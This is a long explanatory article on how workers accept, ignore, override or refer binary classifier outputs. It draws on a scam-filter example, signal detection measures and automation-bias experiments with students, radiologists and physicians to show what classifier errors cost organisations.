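# Accepting, ignoring or referring AI classifier outputs, and what the errors cost organisations

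## Classifier outputs, errors and the ways a worker can respond

A binary classifier is a computer program that sorts cases into two groups: scam or not, tumour or not, fraud or not. Organisations use such programs to get through more emails, scans, payments and faces than their staff could examine alone. Often the program only flags a case, and a worker then acts on it or does nothing.

The cost of an error depends a good deal on how the worker responds. If a filter misses a scam email, the clerk who opens it might recognise the scam and delete it, losing a few seconds, or pay the attached invoice, which may cost the company a great deal. Similarly, a correct warning does not help a worker who never reads warnings. Computer scientists, psychologists and management researchers have each studied part of this process, but they use different words for it, so the terms need some care.

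### Scores, thresholds and errors

Many classifiers produce a score, which is then turned into a yes or no. Google's *Thresholds and the confusion matrix*, a lesson for programmers, describes a spam filter that gives each email a number between 0 and 1, the estimated probability that it is spam. Someone has to choose a threshold, and the filter flags any email that scores above it. If two emails score 0.99 and 0.51, the filter flags both with a threshold of 0.5 but only the first with a threshold of 0.95. Google advises against using 0.5, the obvious choice, when one kind of mistake is worse than the other or one category is much rarer than the other.

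A classifier's output is positive when it flags a case as looking like what it is meant to find, and negative when it doesn't. Each output can be right or wrong, which gives four possible outcomes. For an email scam filter, a true positive is a scam that it flags, and a false positive is a legitimate email that it flags. A true negative is a legitimate email that it doesn't flag, and a false negative is a scam that it misses.

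Saberi (2022), in *The Human Factor in AI Safety*, imagines an insurance company that receives 260 emails in a day, 60 of them scams, and has two scam classifiers to choose from. The counts below keep those totals, but the split between the outcomes is invented for illustration. The wide classifier has a low threshold, so it flags more emails than the narrow one, which has a high threshold.

| | Wide classifier | Narrow classifier |
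|---|---|---|
| True positives (scams flagged) | 54 | 42 |
| False negatives (scams missed) | 6 | 18 |
| False positives (legitimate emails flagged) | 20 | 4 |
| True negatives (legitimate emails not flagged) | 180 | 196 |
| Precision | 73% | 91% |
| Recall | 90% | 70% |

Switching from the wide classifier to the narrow one spares the office 16 false alarms but lets 12 more scams through. Any change of threshold involves a similar trade-off. A higher threshold generally produces fewer flags, both correct and incorrect, so false positives fall while false negatives rise. To reduce both at once, the office would need a classifier whose scores separate scams from ordinary mail more cleanly.

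Precision is the share of flagged cases that are truly positive, so it is useful to someone deciding whether to believe a flag. In the table, the wide classifier flags 74 emails, of which 54 are scams, so its precision is 73%. Recall is the share of truly positive cases that the classifier flags, so it is useful to someone worried about missed cases. The wide classifier flags 54 of the 60 scams, so its recall is 90%.

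Accuracy, the share of all outputs that are right, doesn't show how the two classifiers' errors differ. The wide classifier is right on 234 of the 260 emails (90%) and the narrow one on 238 (just under 92%), so the narrow one scores slightly higher even though it misses three times as many scams. A filter that never flagged anything would be right on 77% of the emails.

Precision also depends on the base rate, the share of all cases that are truly positive. In the example, the base rate is high, at 60 out of 260, or 23%. Suppose that on a quiet day the same 200 legitimate emails arrive with only 10 scams. If the wide classifier performs as before, it catches 9 of the scams and again flags 20 legitimate emails. Recall is still 90%, but precision drops to 9 out of 29, or 31%. Most of the flags are now wrong even though the classifier hasn't changed, so a worker who learned to trust them on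 the busy day would have good reason to reconsider.

Whether precision or recall should take priority depends on what the classifier flags. Saberi contrasts the scam filter with a video service that marks films as suitable for children. A false positive from the video service recommends an unsuitable film for a child, so a parent who follows every recommendation needs high precision. An office worker who trusts the scam filter in the same way needs high recall, because she will treat any unflagged message as safe.

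### What a worker can do with an output

The worker sees only whether an email is flagged, not which of the four outcomes has occurred. Of the wide classifier's 74 flags, 20 are mistakes, and nothing on the screen shows which. It leaves 186 emails unflagged, 6 of which are scams. The narrow classifier leaves 214 unflagged, 18 of which are scams, so the absence of a flag is less reassuring.

She has four ways to respond:

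- Accept: she acts as the output says. She deletes the flagged email, or answers the unflagged one as usual.
- Ignore: she decides without using the output.
- Override: she considers the output and decides against it.
- Refer: she passes the case to another person or system for a decision, for instance the company's security desk.

A worker who ignores a warning and one who overrides it may both reply to a flagged email, but only the one who overrides it has taken the warning into account. This difference is hard to observe. A worker who ignores every flag will still sometimes act in line with a flag by coincidence, and a log of her decisions would show those cases as agreement. Accepting a negative output is even harder to observe, because it looks like ordinary work.

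The European Union's AI Act writes some of these responses into law. It requires human oversight of high-risk systems, and the powers listed in the European Commission's *Article 14* include deciding not to use the system, or to "disregard, override or reverse the output". *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework for such oversight, includes escalating a decision among the possible interventions, as well as changing the system as a whole, for example by retraining it. Under this framework, an overseer must have both the understanding to recognise when to act and enough control to carry out the action. A clerk who spots a wrongly flagged email but has no way to release it lacks that control.

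All this is simplest when the output reaches a worker before anything happens, but not every system works that way. Gaube and colleagues distinguish AI that assists people with a task from AI that executes it, and Saberi draws much the same distinction between "augmentation" and automatic modes. Google's spam filter is automatic. It moves the email to another folder, where the recipient may never look. The filter in the insurance office is advisory. It puts a warning on the email and leaves it in the inbox. With an automatic system, a false positive takes effect at once, and a person can only undo it afterwards, if she notices it and has the authority. Saberi stresses that authority and expects much worse accidents where workers check the outputs but can't override them. In practice, an advisory system is close to an automatic one if its user approves everything within a second.

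In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) call the advising arrangement "AI-as-advisor" and describe it as the dominant way of deploying predictive AI alongside human experts. They see its weakness as the need for the person to tell good advice from bad. People sometimes follow wrong advice, which is over-reliance, and sometimes reject correct advice, which is under-reliance. Identifying either error requires knowing what the email really was as well as how the worker responded. For example, a worker who accepts all 260 outputs of the wide classifier follows correct advice 234 times and over-relies 26 times.

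### Sensitivity and criterion

Some experiments on these responses report two measures from signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people tell two kinds of thing apart on uncertain evidence. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is how well a reviewer tells the two kinds of case apart. The criterion, written c, is how much evidence the reviewer wants before calling a case positive. It is the human counterpart of a classifier's threshold. (Doctors often use the word "sensitivity" for recall, which is something else.)

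Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the formulas. Let H be the hit rate, the share of real positives that the reviewer calls positive, which is recall under another name. Let F be the false-alarm rate, the share of real negatives that the reviewer wrongly calls positive. Then:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. A proportion of 0.50 gives 0, 0.84 gives about 1, 0.98 gives about 2, and 0.16 gives about −1. A d′ of 0 means the reviewer cannot tell the two kinds apart. A c of 0 means the reviewer leans neither way, a negative c means they lean towards saying "yes", and a positive c means they lean away from it.

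The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives a hypothetical case that shows why two numbers are needed. Two people study a set of faces, then look at a mixture of old and new faces and say which ones they have seen before. The first recognises 84% of the old faces and wrongly claims to recognise 16% of the new ones. The second recognises 98% of the old faces but also claims to recognise half of the new ones. Averaged over old and new faces, the first person is right 84% of the time and the second 74%, but their memories are equally good, because d′ is 1 − (−1) = 2 for the first and 2 − 0 = 2 for the second. The two people differ in c, which is 0 for the first and −1 for the second, because the second says "yes" on weaker evidence.

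The same calculation works for the two scam filters. The wide classifier has a d′ of 2.56 and a c of 0, and the narrow one has a d′ of 2.58 and a c of 0.76. So they are almost equally good at telling scams from legitimate emails, but the narrow one needs stronger evidence before it flags an email.

The distinction between sensitivity and criterion matters when choosing a remedy. Stanislaw and Todorov report that factory inspectors often find fewer faulty items as a shift goes on, usually because their criterion has changed rather than because they have lost sensitivity. Remedies that address the criterion would fail if the inspectors had become worse at seeing faults. Radiologists' disagreements about the same X-ray were also unexplained until differing criteria were found to be part of the cause.

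The measures assume that the evidence for each kind of case follows a bell curve and that the two curves have the same spread. Stanislaw and Todorov consider the equal-spread assumption particularly doubtful. When it fails, d′ varies with the criterion and no longer measures sensitivity alone.

Researchers who record only accuracy can miss a change in the kinds of errors people make. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) reports an experiment in which 290 people judged whether a given theme was present in a set of 16 words. Some worked alone, some received AI recommendations that were right 70% of the time, and some could explore the evidence with AI help but got no recommendation. Neither accuracy nor sensitivity differed significantly between the groups. The criterion, which measures how much evidence people need before they say "yes", was 0.19 to 0.34 lower in the three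 groups that saw recommendations, but not significantly lower in the group that explored without one. Seeing a recommendation therefore shifted the mix of errors away from misses and towards false positives.

The shift is modest, though. Participants started from a cautious baseline of 1.16, so the recommendations made them less strict but not lax. They were also lay people, who solved ten word puzzles in training and ten in the test. Benk and Miller's claim that experts are just as susceptible is based on differences in task knowledge among these participants, not on a trial with professionals.

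### Skeptics, interactors and delegators

People also differ in how they treat the same output. *The Human Factor in AI-Based Decision-Making*, by Philip Meissner and Christoph Keding (MIT Sloan Management Review, 2021), provides the best-known labels for these differences. Skeptics do not follow AI recommendations and prefer to control the process themselves. Interactors weigh the recommendation against their own judgement. Delegators largely hand the decision to the AI, partly to lower their own perceived risk, and may treat its advice as insurance in case something goes wrong. Of the four responses, skeptics mostly choose to ignore the output and delegators mostly accept it, while interactors may choose any response except ignoring it.

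Meissner and Keding gave 140 senior executives in the United States the same decision, whether to invest in a new technology that might open up business opportunities. They told all the executives that an AI system had recommended the investment, then asked them how likely they were to invest, how much money they would commit, and what AI input they preferred. Executives with some decision-making styles invested up to 18% more than others on the same advice. Those with a rational style seemed reluctant to give up autonomy, while those with an avoidant style, who tend to postpone decisions, were happy to delegate.

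This study is decent evidence that identical advice can lead to different choices, but weak support for a theory of how workers handle classifier outputs. The investment was hypothetical, so nobody could lose money, and nobody had to check a flag against an email or a scan. Because the scenario had no known right answer, the study cannot show whether the executives who invested more relied too much on the advice or sensibly followed good advice. The three types are an inference from decision-making styles, and "up to 18%" is the top of a range.

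A related experiment has the same gap. In *Managerial overreliance on AI-augmented decision-making processes*, Keding and Meissner (2021) gave 150 senior executives a written scenario about research and development spending and found that the executives trusted AI advice more than human advice. The title calls this overreliance, but greater trust is not the same as following wrong advice.

Saberi applied the three types to classifiers, using invented characters rather than data. Jess, a delegator at the insurance company, trusts the scam filter and falls for a phishing email. John, a skeptic at a mine, believes that most evacuation alerts are false and keeps ignoring them until workers are hurt. Saberi allows for people in between, citing research on judges who gave longer sentences to defendants with higher algorithmic risk scores. These judges let the scores influence their decisions without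 deferring to them completely. The same person may also respond differently from one day to the next, weighing every flag on Monday morning and accepting them without scrutiny on Friday afternoon. Meissner and Keding gave each executive a single decision, so their study could not have detected such changes.

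## What each response does with correct and incorrect outputs

Jess, the delegator at the insurance company, believes an incorrect output, while John, the skeptic at the mine, disbelieves correct alerts. Saberi extends this contrast into a table for the company's scam filter. For each type of worker and each of the four outcomes, Saberi estimates the severity of the possible harm as insignificant, minor, moderate, major or catastrophic. An entry of "NA" seems to mean that the combination creates no risk worth rating.

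| | Skeptic | Delegator |
|---|---|---|
| True positive | Minor to catastrophic | NA |
| False positive | NA | Insignificant to major |
| True negative | NA | NA |
| False negative | NA | Moderate to catastrophic |

A skeptic ignores a correct warning and answers the scam. A delegator answers a scam because the filter didn't flag it, or deletes a legitimate email because the filter did. Deleting a legitimate email might lead to a late-payment fee or lose the company a customer's goodwill. If the table is right, a more accurate filter doesn't help a skeptic, since all the harm in the skeptic column comes from outputs that were already correct.

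Saberi estimated these ranges in a conceptual paper with no data. Saberi's explanation beside them differs slightly, in that a delegator who answers a missed scam causes major to catastrophic harm, with no mention of moderate harm. The ranges are wide partly because they also cover a different response, referral. A skeptic who answers a scam himself causes major or catastrophic harm, but one who refers it to a colleague who heeds the filter causes only minor to moderate harm. The low end of the delegator's false-positive range also comes from referral, to a colleague who checks the flag again.

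The skeptic's column has a bigger problem, because Saberi assumes that a skeptic treats every email as genuine. A worker who ignores the filter still has her own judgement and might recognise the scam. If she did treat every email as genuine, she would also answer the scams that the filter missed, so the "NA" for false negatives would be wrong. The "NA" could be defended on the grounds that those scams would have fooled her with or without a filter, but by that standard the delegator's entry should cover only the missed scams that the delegator would have caught alone.

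Interactors have no column because an interactor might accept one flag, override the next and refer a third, and no single rating would fit all three responses.

### Every outcome under every response

The grid's columns are responses rather than types of people, which makes it easier to trace what happens to an email. Here, referring an email means passing it to a colleague and following the colleague's decision.

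| | Accept | Ignore | Refer |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positive (flagged scam) | She deletes the scam | She deletes it if she recognises it herself, and otherwise answers it | The colleague confirms the flag, or clears the scam by mistake |
| False positive (flagged legitimate email) | She deletes a legitimate email | She answers it as usual, unless it looks suspicious to her too | The colleague releases it after a delay, or wrongly confirms the flag |
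| True negative (unflagged legitimate email) | She answers it as usual | She answers it as usual, unless she wrongly suspects it | The colleague almost always clears it, at some cost in time |
| False negative (unflagged scam) | She answers the scam | She answers it unless she recognises it herself | The colleague may catch it, but she has little reason to refer it |

The table has no column for overriding because overriding is the reverse of accepting. Someone who overrides the filter answers the messages it flagged and deletes the ones it passed, which corrects the filter's mistakes but introduces a mistake wherever the filter was right.

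The results depend only on the classifier when its outputs are accepted, and only on the worker when they are ignored. With the wide classifier from the running example (54 scams caught, 6 missed, 20 legitimate emails flagged), the day's 260 emails might turn out as follows. The counts and the people's detection rates are invented.

| Response | Scams answered | Legitimate emails deleted |
|---|---|---|
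| Accept every output | 6 | 20 |
| Ignore the filter and treat every email as genuine | 60 | 0 |
| Ignore the filter, spot half the scams, wrongly delete 5% of legitimate mail | 30 | 10 |
| Refer every flag to a colleague who recognises 95% of scams and clears 90% of legitimate mail | 8.7 | 2 |

The second row is Saberi's skeptic, and the third is a skeptic with moderately good judgement. They differ by 30 scams a day, so the assumption that a skeptic treats every email as genuine matters a lot. To do better than the filter on both counts, a worker who ignores it would have to spot more than 90% of the scams and wrongly delete fewer than 10% of the legitimate emails.

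Referring every flag lets through more scams than accepting every flag, because the colleague wrongly clears 5% of the 54 flagged scams, or 2.7 on average, on top of the 6 that the filter missed. Referral also saves 18 legitimate emails, but it requires 74 checks a day. The calculation probably overstates the colleague's accuracy, because it uses the same 90% for every legitimate email, and the flagged ones may well be those that look most like scams.

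Few people ignore a classifier completely. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) describes a sliding scale of use, based on how much evidence a person wants before calling a case positive. This amount is the person's criterion. A person ignores the system if they want the same amount of evidence whether or not it raises an alarm. If they want less after an alarm and more without one, they are using the system, and the gap between the two criteria measures how much weight they give it.

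Sixty students played factory inspectors, judging from the length of a rectangle whether an item was defective. A red or green signal showed a classifier's opinion. Some students had a hard version of the task, in which their own sensitivity (d′) was about 1, and on half of the trials they had help from a classifier with a d′ of 2.3. The gap between their criteria for calling an item defective after a red signal and after a green one should have been 3.9 but averaged only 2.0, so they gave the classifier about half the weight they should have. Their d′ with the classifier's help was 2.0, lower than the classifier's own, so they would have told defective items from intact ones better by accepting every output.

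Judging rectangles is very different from processing invoices, and the students had little reason to defer to a classifier they had first used minutes earlier. Still, *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* describes the same tendency in most studies of alarm systems, where people do more of the task themselves than is warranted and the joint result is often worse than the system would achieve alone.

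### When a positive output means "safe"

The tables so far all cover a classifier that flags danger, but the video service in Saberi's other example marks films as suitable for children. Elizabeth, another invented character, trusts the service completely and sometimes leaves her nine-year-old daughter to watch the rest of a film alone. The service has 260 films, of which 60 are suitable.

Suppose two versions of the service have the same counts as the two scam filters. The wide version recommends 74 films, 20 of them unsuitable, and the narrow version recommends 46, 4 of them unsuitable. If Elizabeth picks a recommended film at random, the chance that it is unsuitable is 27% with the wide version and 9% with the narrow one, so she is safer with the narrow one. It overlooks 18 suitable films, but that only leaves her with less to choose from. Jess, however, is safer with the wide scam filter,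 because it misses 6 scams and the narrow one misses 18.

A delegator is in most danger when the classifier leads her to treat something harmful as safe. With the scam filter, this happens when a scam goes unflagged, which is a false negative. With the film service, it happens when an unsuitable film is labelled suitable, which is a false positive. Jess therefore needs high recall, while Elizabeth needs high precision. This difference depends partly on which category the classifier flags. If the service flagged unsuitable films instead, Elizabeth would also need high recall, even though the films and the program's assessments of them would be the same.

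Precision also suits Elizabeth because she can choose a few films from the list and leave the rest, so she cares what share of the list is wrong. Jess has to deal with every email that arrives, so she cares how many of the scams get past the filter.

The skeptic's risk also changes, from true positives with the scam filter to true negatives with the film service, when the service correctly leaves a film off its list and he plays it anyway. Saberi's table therefore applies only to classifiers that flag danger. A hospital that used it for a program that certifies scans as normal would put its safeguards in the wrong places.

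### Responding to alarms and to silence

A worker can also respond differently to flags and to their absence. For example, she might delete every email the filter flags but still read the unflagged ones warily. In *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, Meyer calls the response to flags compliance and the response to their absence reliance. An experiment in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001) had suggested this distinction.

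Compliance means acting on an alarm, whether it is true or false. In Douer and Meyer's description, a compliant operator quickly turns from her current activity to the alarm and starts to deal with it. Reliance means getting on with other work when there is no alarm, and counting on the system to signal any problem. This sense is narrower than the one in "over-reliance", which means following wrong advice, whether that is a false alarm or a missed problem. Both terms describe behaviour, and *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* points out that neither implies a particular cause such as trust. For example, a clerk who answers an unflagged email may never have thought about the filter.

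In principle, compliance should depend on precision, the share of flags that are right, and reliance should depend on the share of unflagged cases that are truly negative. These figures are 73% and 97% (180 of 186 unflagged emails are legitimate) for the wide scam filter, and 91% and 92% (196 of 214) for the narrow one. If the office switches from the wide filter to the narrow one, its staff should therefore trust a flag more and the absence of a flag a little less. Simply telling them to trust the new filter more would be bad advice for the 214 emails a day that it doesn't flag.

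People don't keep the two responses this separate. *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning* (2014) reports that compliance stayed fairly stable when the accuracy of silence changed, but reliance varied with both the accuracy of silence and the precision of the alarms. If office workers behave the same way, the wide filter's 20 false alarms a day could make them suspicious of unflagged mail too, even though nearly all of it is fine. They would waste time checking it, but they might also catch one or two of the 6 missed scams.

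### Right and wrong overrides

Compliance and reliance take no account of whether the output was correct. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, sort decisions by whether the person followed the advice and whether the advice was right. This gives four results, for which Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, use these names:

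- Correct adherence: following correct advice.
- Detrimental adherence: following wrong advice, which is over-reliance.
- Corrective overriding: rejecting wrong advice.
- Detrimental overriding: rejecting correct advice, which is under-reliance.

When there are only two possible answers, a final decision is right after correct adherence or corrective overriding. The AI's own advice is right in the cases of correct adherence and detrimental overriding. Subtracting one from the other gives a simple test of whether the person is any help:

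final accuracy − AI accuracy = corrective overriding − detrimental overriding

A reviewer improves on the AI only if she overrides more wrong recommendations than correct ones. How often she agrees with the AI is a much weaker indicator of whether she does so. Schoeffer and colleagues give the example of a person who receives ten recommendations, seven of them correct, and follows seven and overrides three. She gets all ten decisions right if she overrides the three wrong recommendations, but only four right if she overrides three correct ones, even though her rate of agreement is the same in both cases.

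Mishra and colleagues measured the four results in an experiment. They asked 240 people to judge whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable, with advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time.

| | Correct advice | Wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Followed | 54.2% of trials | 15.3% |
| Overridden | 20.8% | 9.7% |

Detrimental overrides were more than twice as common as corrective ones, so participants were right in about 64% of trials, compared with the 75% they would have achieved by accepting all the advice. They rejected 39% of the wrong advice and 28% of the correct advice, which shows some ability to tell the two apart. But correct advice was three times as common, so most of their overrides rejected correct advice. A reviewer of a fairly accurate classifier needs to be quite selective for her overrides to correct more errors than they introduce.

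The participants had some experience of buying or assessing used cars, but the researchers excluded professional dealers and appraisers, who might have been better at deciding when to override the AI. No one judged the cars without advice, so the experiment can't show whether the AI made participants' judgments better or worse.

The same experiment shows why accuracy is a poor guide to how people treat advice. Participants who saw only the AI's overall verdict were right in 61.8% of trials. Those who also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and the specifications, with explanations, were right in 66.9%. The second group did better mainly because they agreed with the AI more, and the AI was usually right. Correct adherence rose from 50.8% to 58.0% of trials, while corrective overriding fell from 10.9% to 8.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. These figures show no sign that the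 fuller display helped people to judge the advice.

The four-way split leaves out a distinction that matters to an organisation, because it combines positive and negative outputs. A worker who accepts every output from the wide scam filter has 26 cases of detrimental adherence a day. In 20 of them the worker deletes a legitimate email, and in 6 the worker answers a scam. The company would want to tell these two errors apart.

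The split also doesn't show whether the output changed anyone's mind, since agreement by coincidence still counts as adherence. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) states that researchers cannot infer reliance when a person's first decision already matches the advice. To find out, an organisation would need to record four things for each case, which *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) lists as the person's unaided judgement, the AI's output, the final decision and the truth. The first three can each be right or wrong, which gives eight possible patterns.

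Researchers can easily collect a first judgement. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies of how people use AI advice. Of these, 20 asked for a decision before showing the advice, and 20 used novices. Schoeffer and colleagues observe that in many real jobs, nobody makes an independent decision before the AI gets involved. The email is already flagged when the clerk opens it. Asking her to decide first would supply the missing judgement, but it might also make her cling to it.

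### Authority to override or stop an automatic system

A worker makes all these responses before anything happens to the email, whereas she can step in only after an automatic filter has acted. Saberi expects the harm to depend on whether the task was suitable for automation, whether the worker has the authority to override a decision, and whether she can stop the system. On this account, the worst accidents happen when a company has automated a task it should have left to people and nobody on the spot can intervene. A safety check may therefore lead the company to switch the system back to giving advice.

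The authority to override individual decisions and the authority to turn the filter off limit harm in different ways. Suppose the wide filter deletes whatever it flags, including 20 legitimate emails on an ordinary day. A clerk who can override the filter restores the ones she hears about. If a faulty update then makes the filter delete every message from the company's largest client, she can restore them one at a time, but the filter keeps deleting new ones until someone turns it off. If she can't do that herself, the losses continue at least until she finds someone who can.

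Skeptics and delegators probably behave differently in automatic mode, although Saberi treats them as much the same because neither interacts with the system. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* describes taking over control as the behavioural opposite of reliance, and cites work on an automated parking system in which drivers' interventions were associated with distrust of it. A skeptic might check the deleted mail regularly, while a delegator waits for a client to complain. The skeptic would also be more likely to switch off a filter that was working well. But the same review cites a proposal that operators prefer manual control yet dislike switching to it, so even a distrustful worker may tolerate several errors before acting.

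Authority is also of little use to someone who never learns of the error. For teams that handle security alerts, *Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations* (2026) proposes recording every alert the system dealt with by itself and having people periodically review a sample of cases. The proposal is untested. In the running example, a reviewer who checked ten of the 74 deleted emails each day would find two or three legitimate ones. If she instead checked ten of the 186 delivered emails each day, she would find a scam about once every three days.

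## Accepting the output: how classifier errors pass through the worker

A clerk who accepts every output from the wide scam filter answers 6 scams and deletes 20 legitimate emails a day. She might have avoided some of those mistakes without the filter. A classifier's error becomes the error of a worker who could have caught it mainly through automation bias, the tendency to favour an automated system's suggestion over other information, even when that information is correct and in plain view. The worker makes what psychologists call an error of commission when she wrongly follows a flag, and an error of omission when she misses a problem because the system didn't flag it.

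### How an output displaces the evidence

In the insurance office, the filter has already flagged or passed an email when the clerk opens it, so she has an answer before she has seen any evidence. Psychologists call such a starting point an anchor, and people usually don't adjust their judgement far enough from it. Having an answer also gives her less reason to keep looking. She may read the amount and the due date on an unflagged invoice but not the sender's address. If she does notice something odd, such as new bank details, she can still explain it away. She may reason that the filter would have caught a scam, so the supplier must have changed banks.

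In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) tested whether people judge differently when they see an AI's assessment before making their own. They asked 150 people in Spain to judge the guilt of defendants in three criminal cases. In each case, the participants read seven testimonies that all pointed the same way, then rated the probability of guilt as high, medium or low. A fictitious AI also assessed each case, and in the third it contradicted the testimonies. In that case, 66% of the participants who made their judgment before seeing the AI's assessment gave the right answer, compared with 37% of those who saw the assessment first.

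Few people adopted the wrong answer outright. Of the 76 participants who saw the assessment first and then had to confirm or modify it, 15 accepted it, 26 gave the right answer and 35 chose "medium". The AI's error mostly made people unsure of evidence that was fairly clear. The effect was smaller in a second experiment, with 260 people and less ambiguous testimonies. When the testimonies pointed to innocence, participants who had seen a wrong assessment rated the probability of guilt at 28 out of 100 on average, compared with 18 for those who hadn't seen it yet.

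### When accepting is reasonable

A worker can follow a wrong output without being biased. Suppose, as before, that a clerk working alone would spot half of all scams, and that she is equally good with the ones the filter flags and the ones it misses. Alone, she would answer 27 of the 54 flagged scams. If she accepts every output, she deletes all 54, but she also answers 3 unflagged scams that she would have caught by herself. Overall she answers 24 fewer scams, so the policy is sensible despite the 3 extra mistakes. The policy looks worse for legitimate mail, because she deletes 20 legitimate emails instead of the 10 she would have deleted alone.

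She could accept the flags and still read the unflagged mail as carefully as she used to. That would catch the 3 scams, but she would have to read 186 emails properly, and if she wrongly suspects 5% of legitimate mail, as in the earlier example, she would delete 9 more genuine messages. An office might reasonably decide that this isn't worth it.

To demonstrate automation bias, an experiment has to show that people followed wrong advice, how well they would have done without the advice, and that they had evidence that should have changed their minds.

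### Copying an error in plain view

In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (2023), Vicente and Matute designed a task that meets both conditions. They invented a disease and asked people to diagnose it from images of tissue made of dark and light cells. Half of the participants learned that samples with mostly dark cells were positive, and the other half learned the opposite rule. Some worked alone, while others saw a "positive" or "negative" label above each sample, supposedly from an AI. The labels were wrong for all 10 samples with 40% dark cells and 60% light cells, and correct for the other 50.

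In the first experiment, with 169 students, those working alone misclassified 0.7 of these ten samples on average, and those with the AI misclassified 2.2. In the second, with 199 online participants, the error rates were 6% without the AI and 35% with it. Deferring to the AI made no sense, because anyone who accepted every label would have been wrong on 17% of all the samples, whereas the unaided students were wrong on fewer than 2%.

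Many participants knew that the AI made mistakes. In the second experiment, 58% of those who used it said afterwards that they had detected errors, as did 81% of participants in a third experiment. Participants copied more errors in the second half of the AI phase than in the first. They may have checked less as they got used to the labels, although fatigue could also explain the increase.

Individual results probably varied widely around the averages. Among the students with AI help, the standard deviation was 3.2 samples around a mean of 2.2, so it seems likely that some copied nearly every error and many copied none. An organisation with staff like these would need to worry about a few people who rely too heavily on the classifier, and a general reminder might be a poor way to reach them.

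The researchers then switched the AI off and asked people to continue without it. In the second experiment, those who had used the AI still misclassified 18% of the problem samples, compared with 5% of those who had never used it. In the third, the error rate was 37% with the AI and 33% after it was removed, a drop that could be due to chance. Participants also saw new samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which had no right answer. Those who had already used the AI put an average of 3.7 out of 5 of these in the category that matched its earlier errors, compared with 2.7 for those who hadn't used it yet.

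Vicente and Matute suggest two explanations. People may need time to start paying full attention again, or they may have learned the AI's rule. The evenly split samples seem to favour learning, because inattention alone would not obviously push guesses in the AI's direction. If workers learn in the same way, staff at a company that replaces a faulty scam filter could go on making some of the old filter's mistakes. But the unaided phase came directly after the AI phase and lasted only 25 or 40 samples, so it does not support the claim that the influence is long-term.

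### Radiologists and physicians

Students diagnosing an invented disease have little at stake and no training for the task. *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023) reports an early pilot with professionals. Six radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions, at least a month apart, and decided each time whether the patient needed a follow-up CT scan. Half of the patients had lung cancer. The radiologists had no AI results in the first session. In the other three, they saw results that the researchers had made up, with 8 false positives, 4 false negatives and 78 correct outputs. The analysis excludes one radiologist because they didn't fully believe the cover story.

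| | Without AI | With wrong AI output |
|---|---|---|
| Unnecessary scans for the 8 healthy patients flagged | 51% | 80% to 86% |
| Cancers missed among the 4 not flagged | 3% | 21% to 33% |

The results for cancers the AI missed are more informative than those for healthy patients it wrongly flagged. Without AI, the radiologists recommended scans for nearly all the patients whose cancers it missed, so they could evidently see something suspicious in the X-rays. They also recommended scans for about half of the healthy patients without AI, so a wrong flag may only have strengthened a suspicion they often already had. Bernstein and colleagues cite an older mammogram study with a similar pattern. When a detection program missed a cancer, 21% of readers who used the program identified it, compared with 46% of readers without it.

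The pilot is too small to give reliable percentages. Five radiologists each assessed eight patients per session, which gives 40 decisions, and the 95% confidence interval for the 51% figure runs from 19% to 82%. The session without AI always came first, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the AI from other changes between sessions. The table shows only the harm done by the AI's errors. When the AI's output was correct, the radiologists were more accurate with it than without it.

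The radiologists never found out during the study whether they had been right. Feedback might help, since workers who see the results of their decisions can learn that a classifier is wrong. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested this with physicians they recruited online. Each physician saw 60 imaginary patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified half of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as barely sensitive. The physician decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately learned whether the patient recovered.

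The classification was worthless. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever their label. The 105 physicians nevertheless treated 89% of the "high" patients and 56% of the "low" ones. At the end, they rated the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100. The right answer for both groups was 50, the difference between the two recovery rates, but the average ratings were 70 for the "high" patients and 51 for the "low" ones.

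The physicians' own choices may partly explain this. A physician who follows the label and treats 89% of 30 patients leaves only about 3 untreated, which is too few to show how many would have recovered without the drug. This limited the physicians' chance of discovering that the label was wrong. Their rating of 70 also matches the recovery rate among treated patients, as if they had not subtracted the recovery rate without the drug.

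Lack of evidence doesn't explain the results of the second experiment as easily. The drug had no effect in this experiment, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. On average, the 118 physicians left about 19 of the 30 "low" patients untreated, so they had many chances to see people recover without the drug. They still rated its effectiveness at 47 for "low" patients and 68 for "high" ones, when the correct rating was 0 for both.

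Vinas and colleagues accept that the physicians may have been sensible to defer to the AI. Doctors learn to follow validated classifications unless they have a strong reason not to, and these physicians knew nothing else about the disease. That is a good defence of their first few decisions, but a weaker one of their final ratings, which asked about results they had just seen. The experiments had no group without labels and no group with labels from a human expert, so they can't show that the AI itself made the difference. An earlier version with members of the public, which did not present the classification as the work of an AI, gave much the same results, so physicians might well trust any official-looking label.

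### Missing the largest errors

Organisations often keep a person in the process to guard against a classifier's worst mistakes. That person can miss small errors, as long as they step in when the output is badly wrong. Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, found that people stepped in slightly less often when the output was badly wrong. Their participants, mostly students in Zurich, used short profiles of American high-school students to predict how each had ranked in a national maths test. They received a recommendation from a statistical model or from another person, and 184 of them could change it before submitting.

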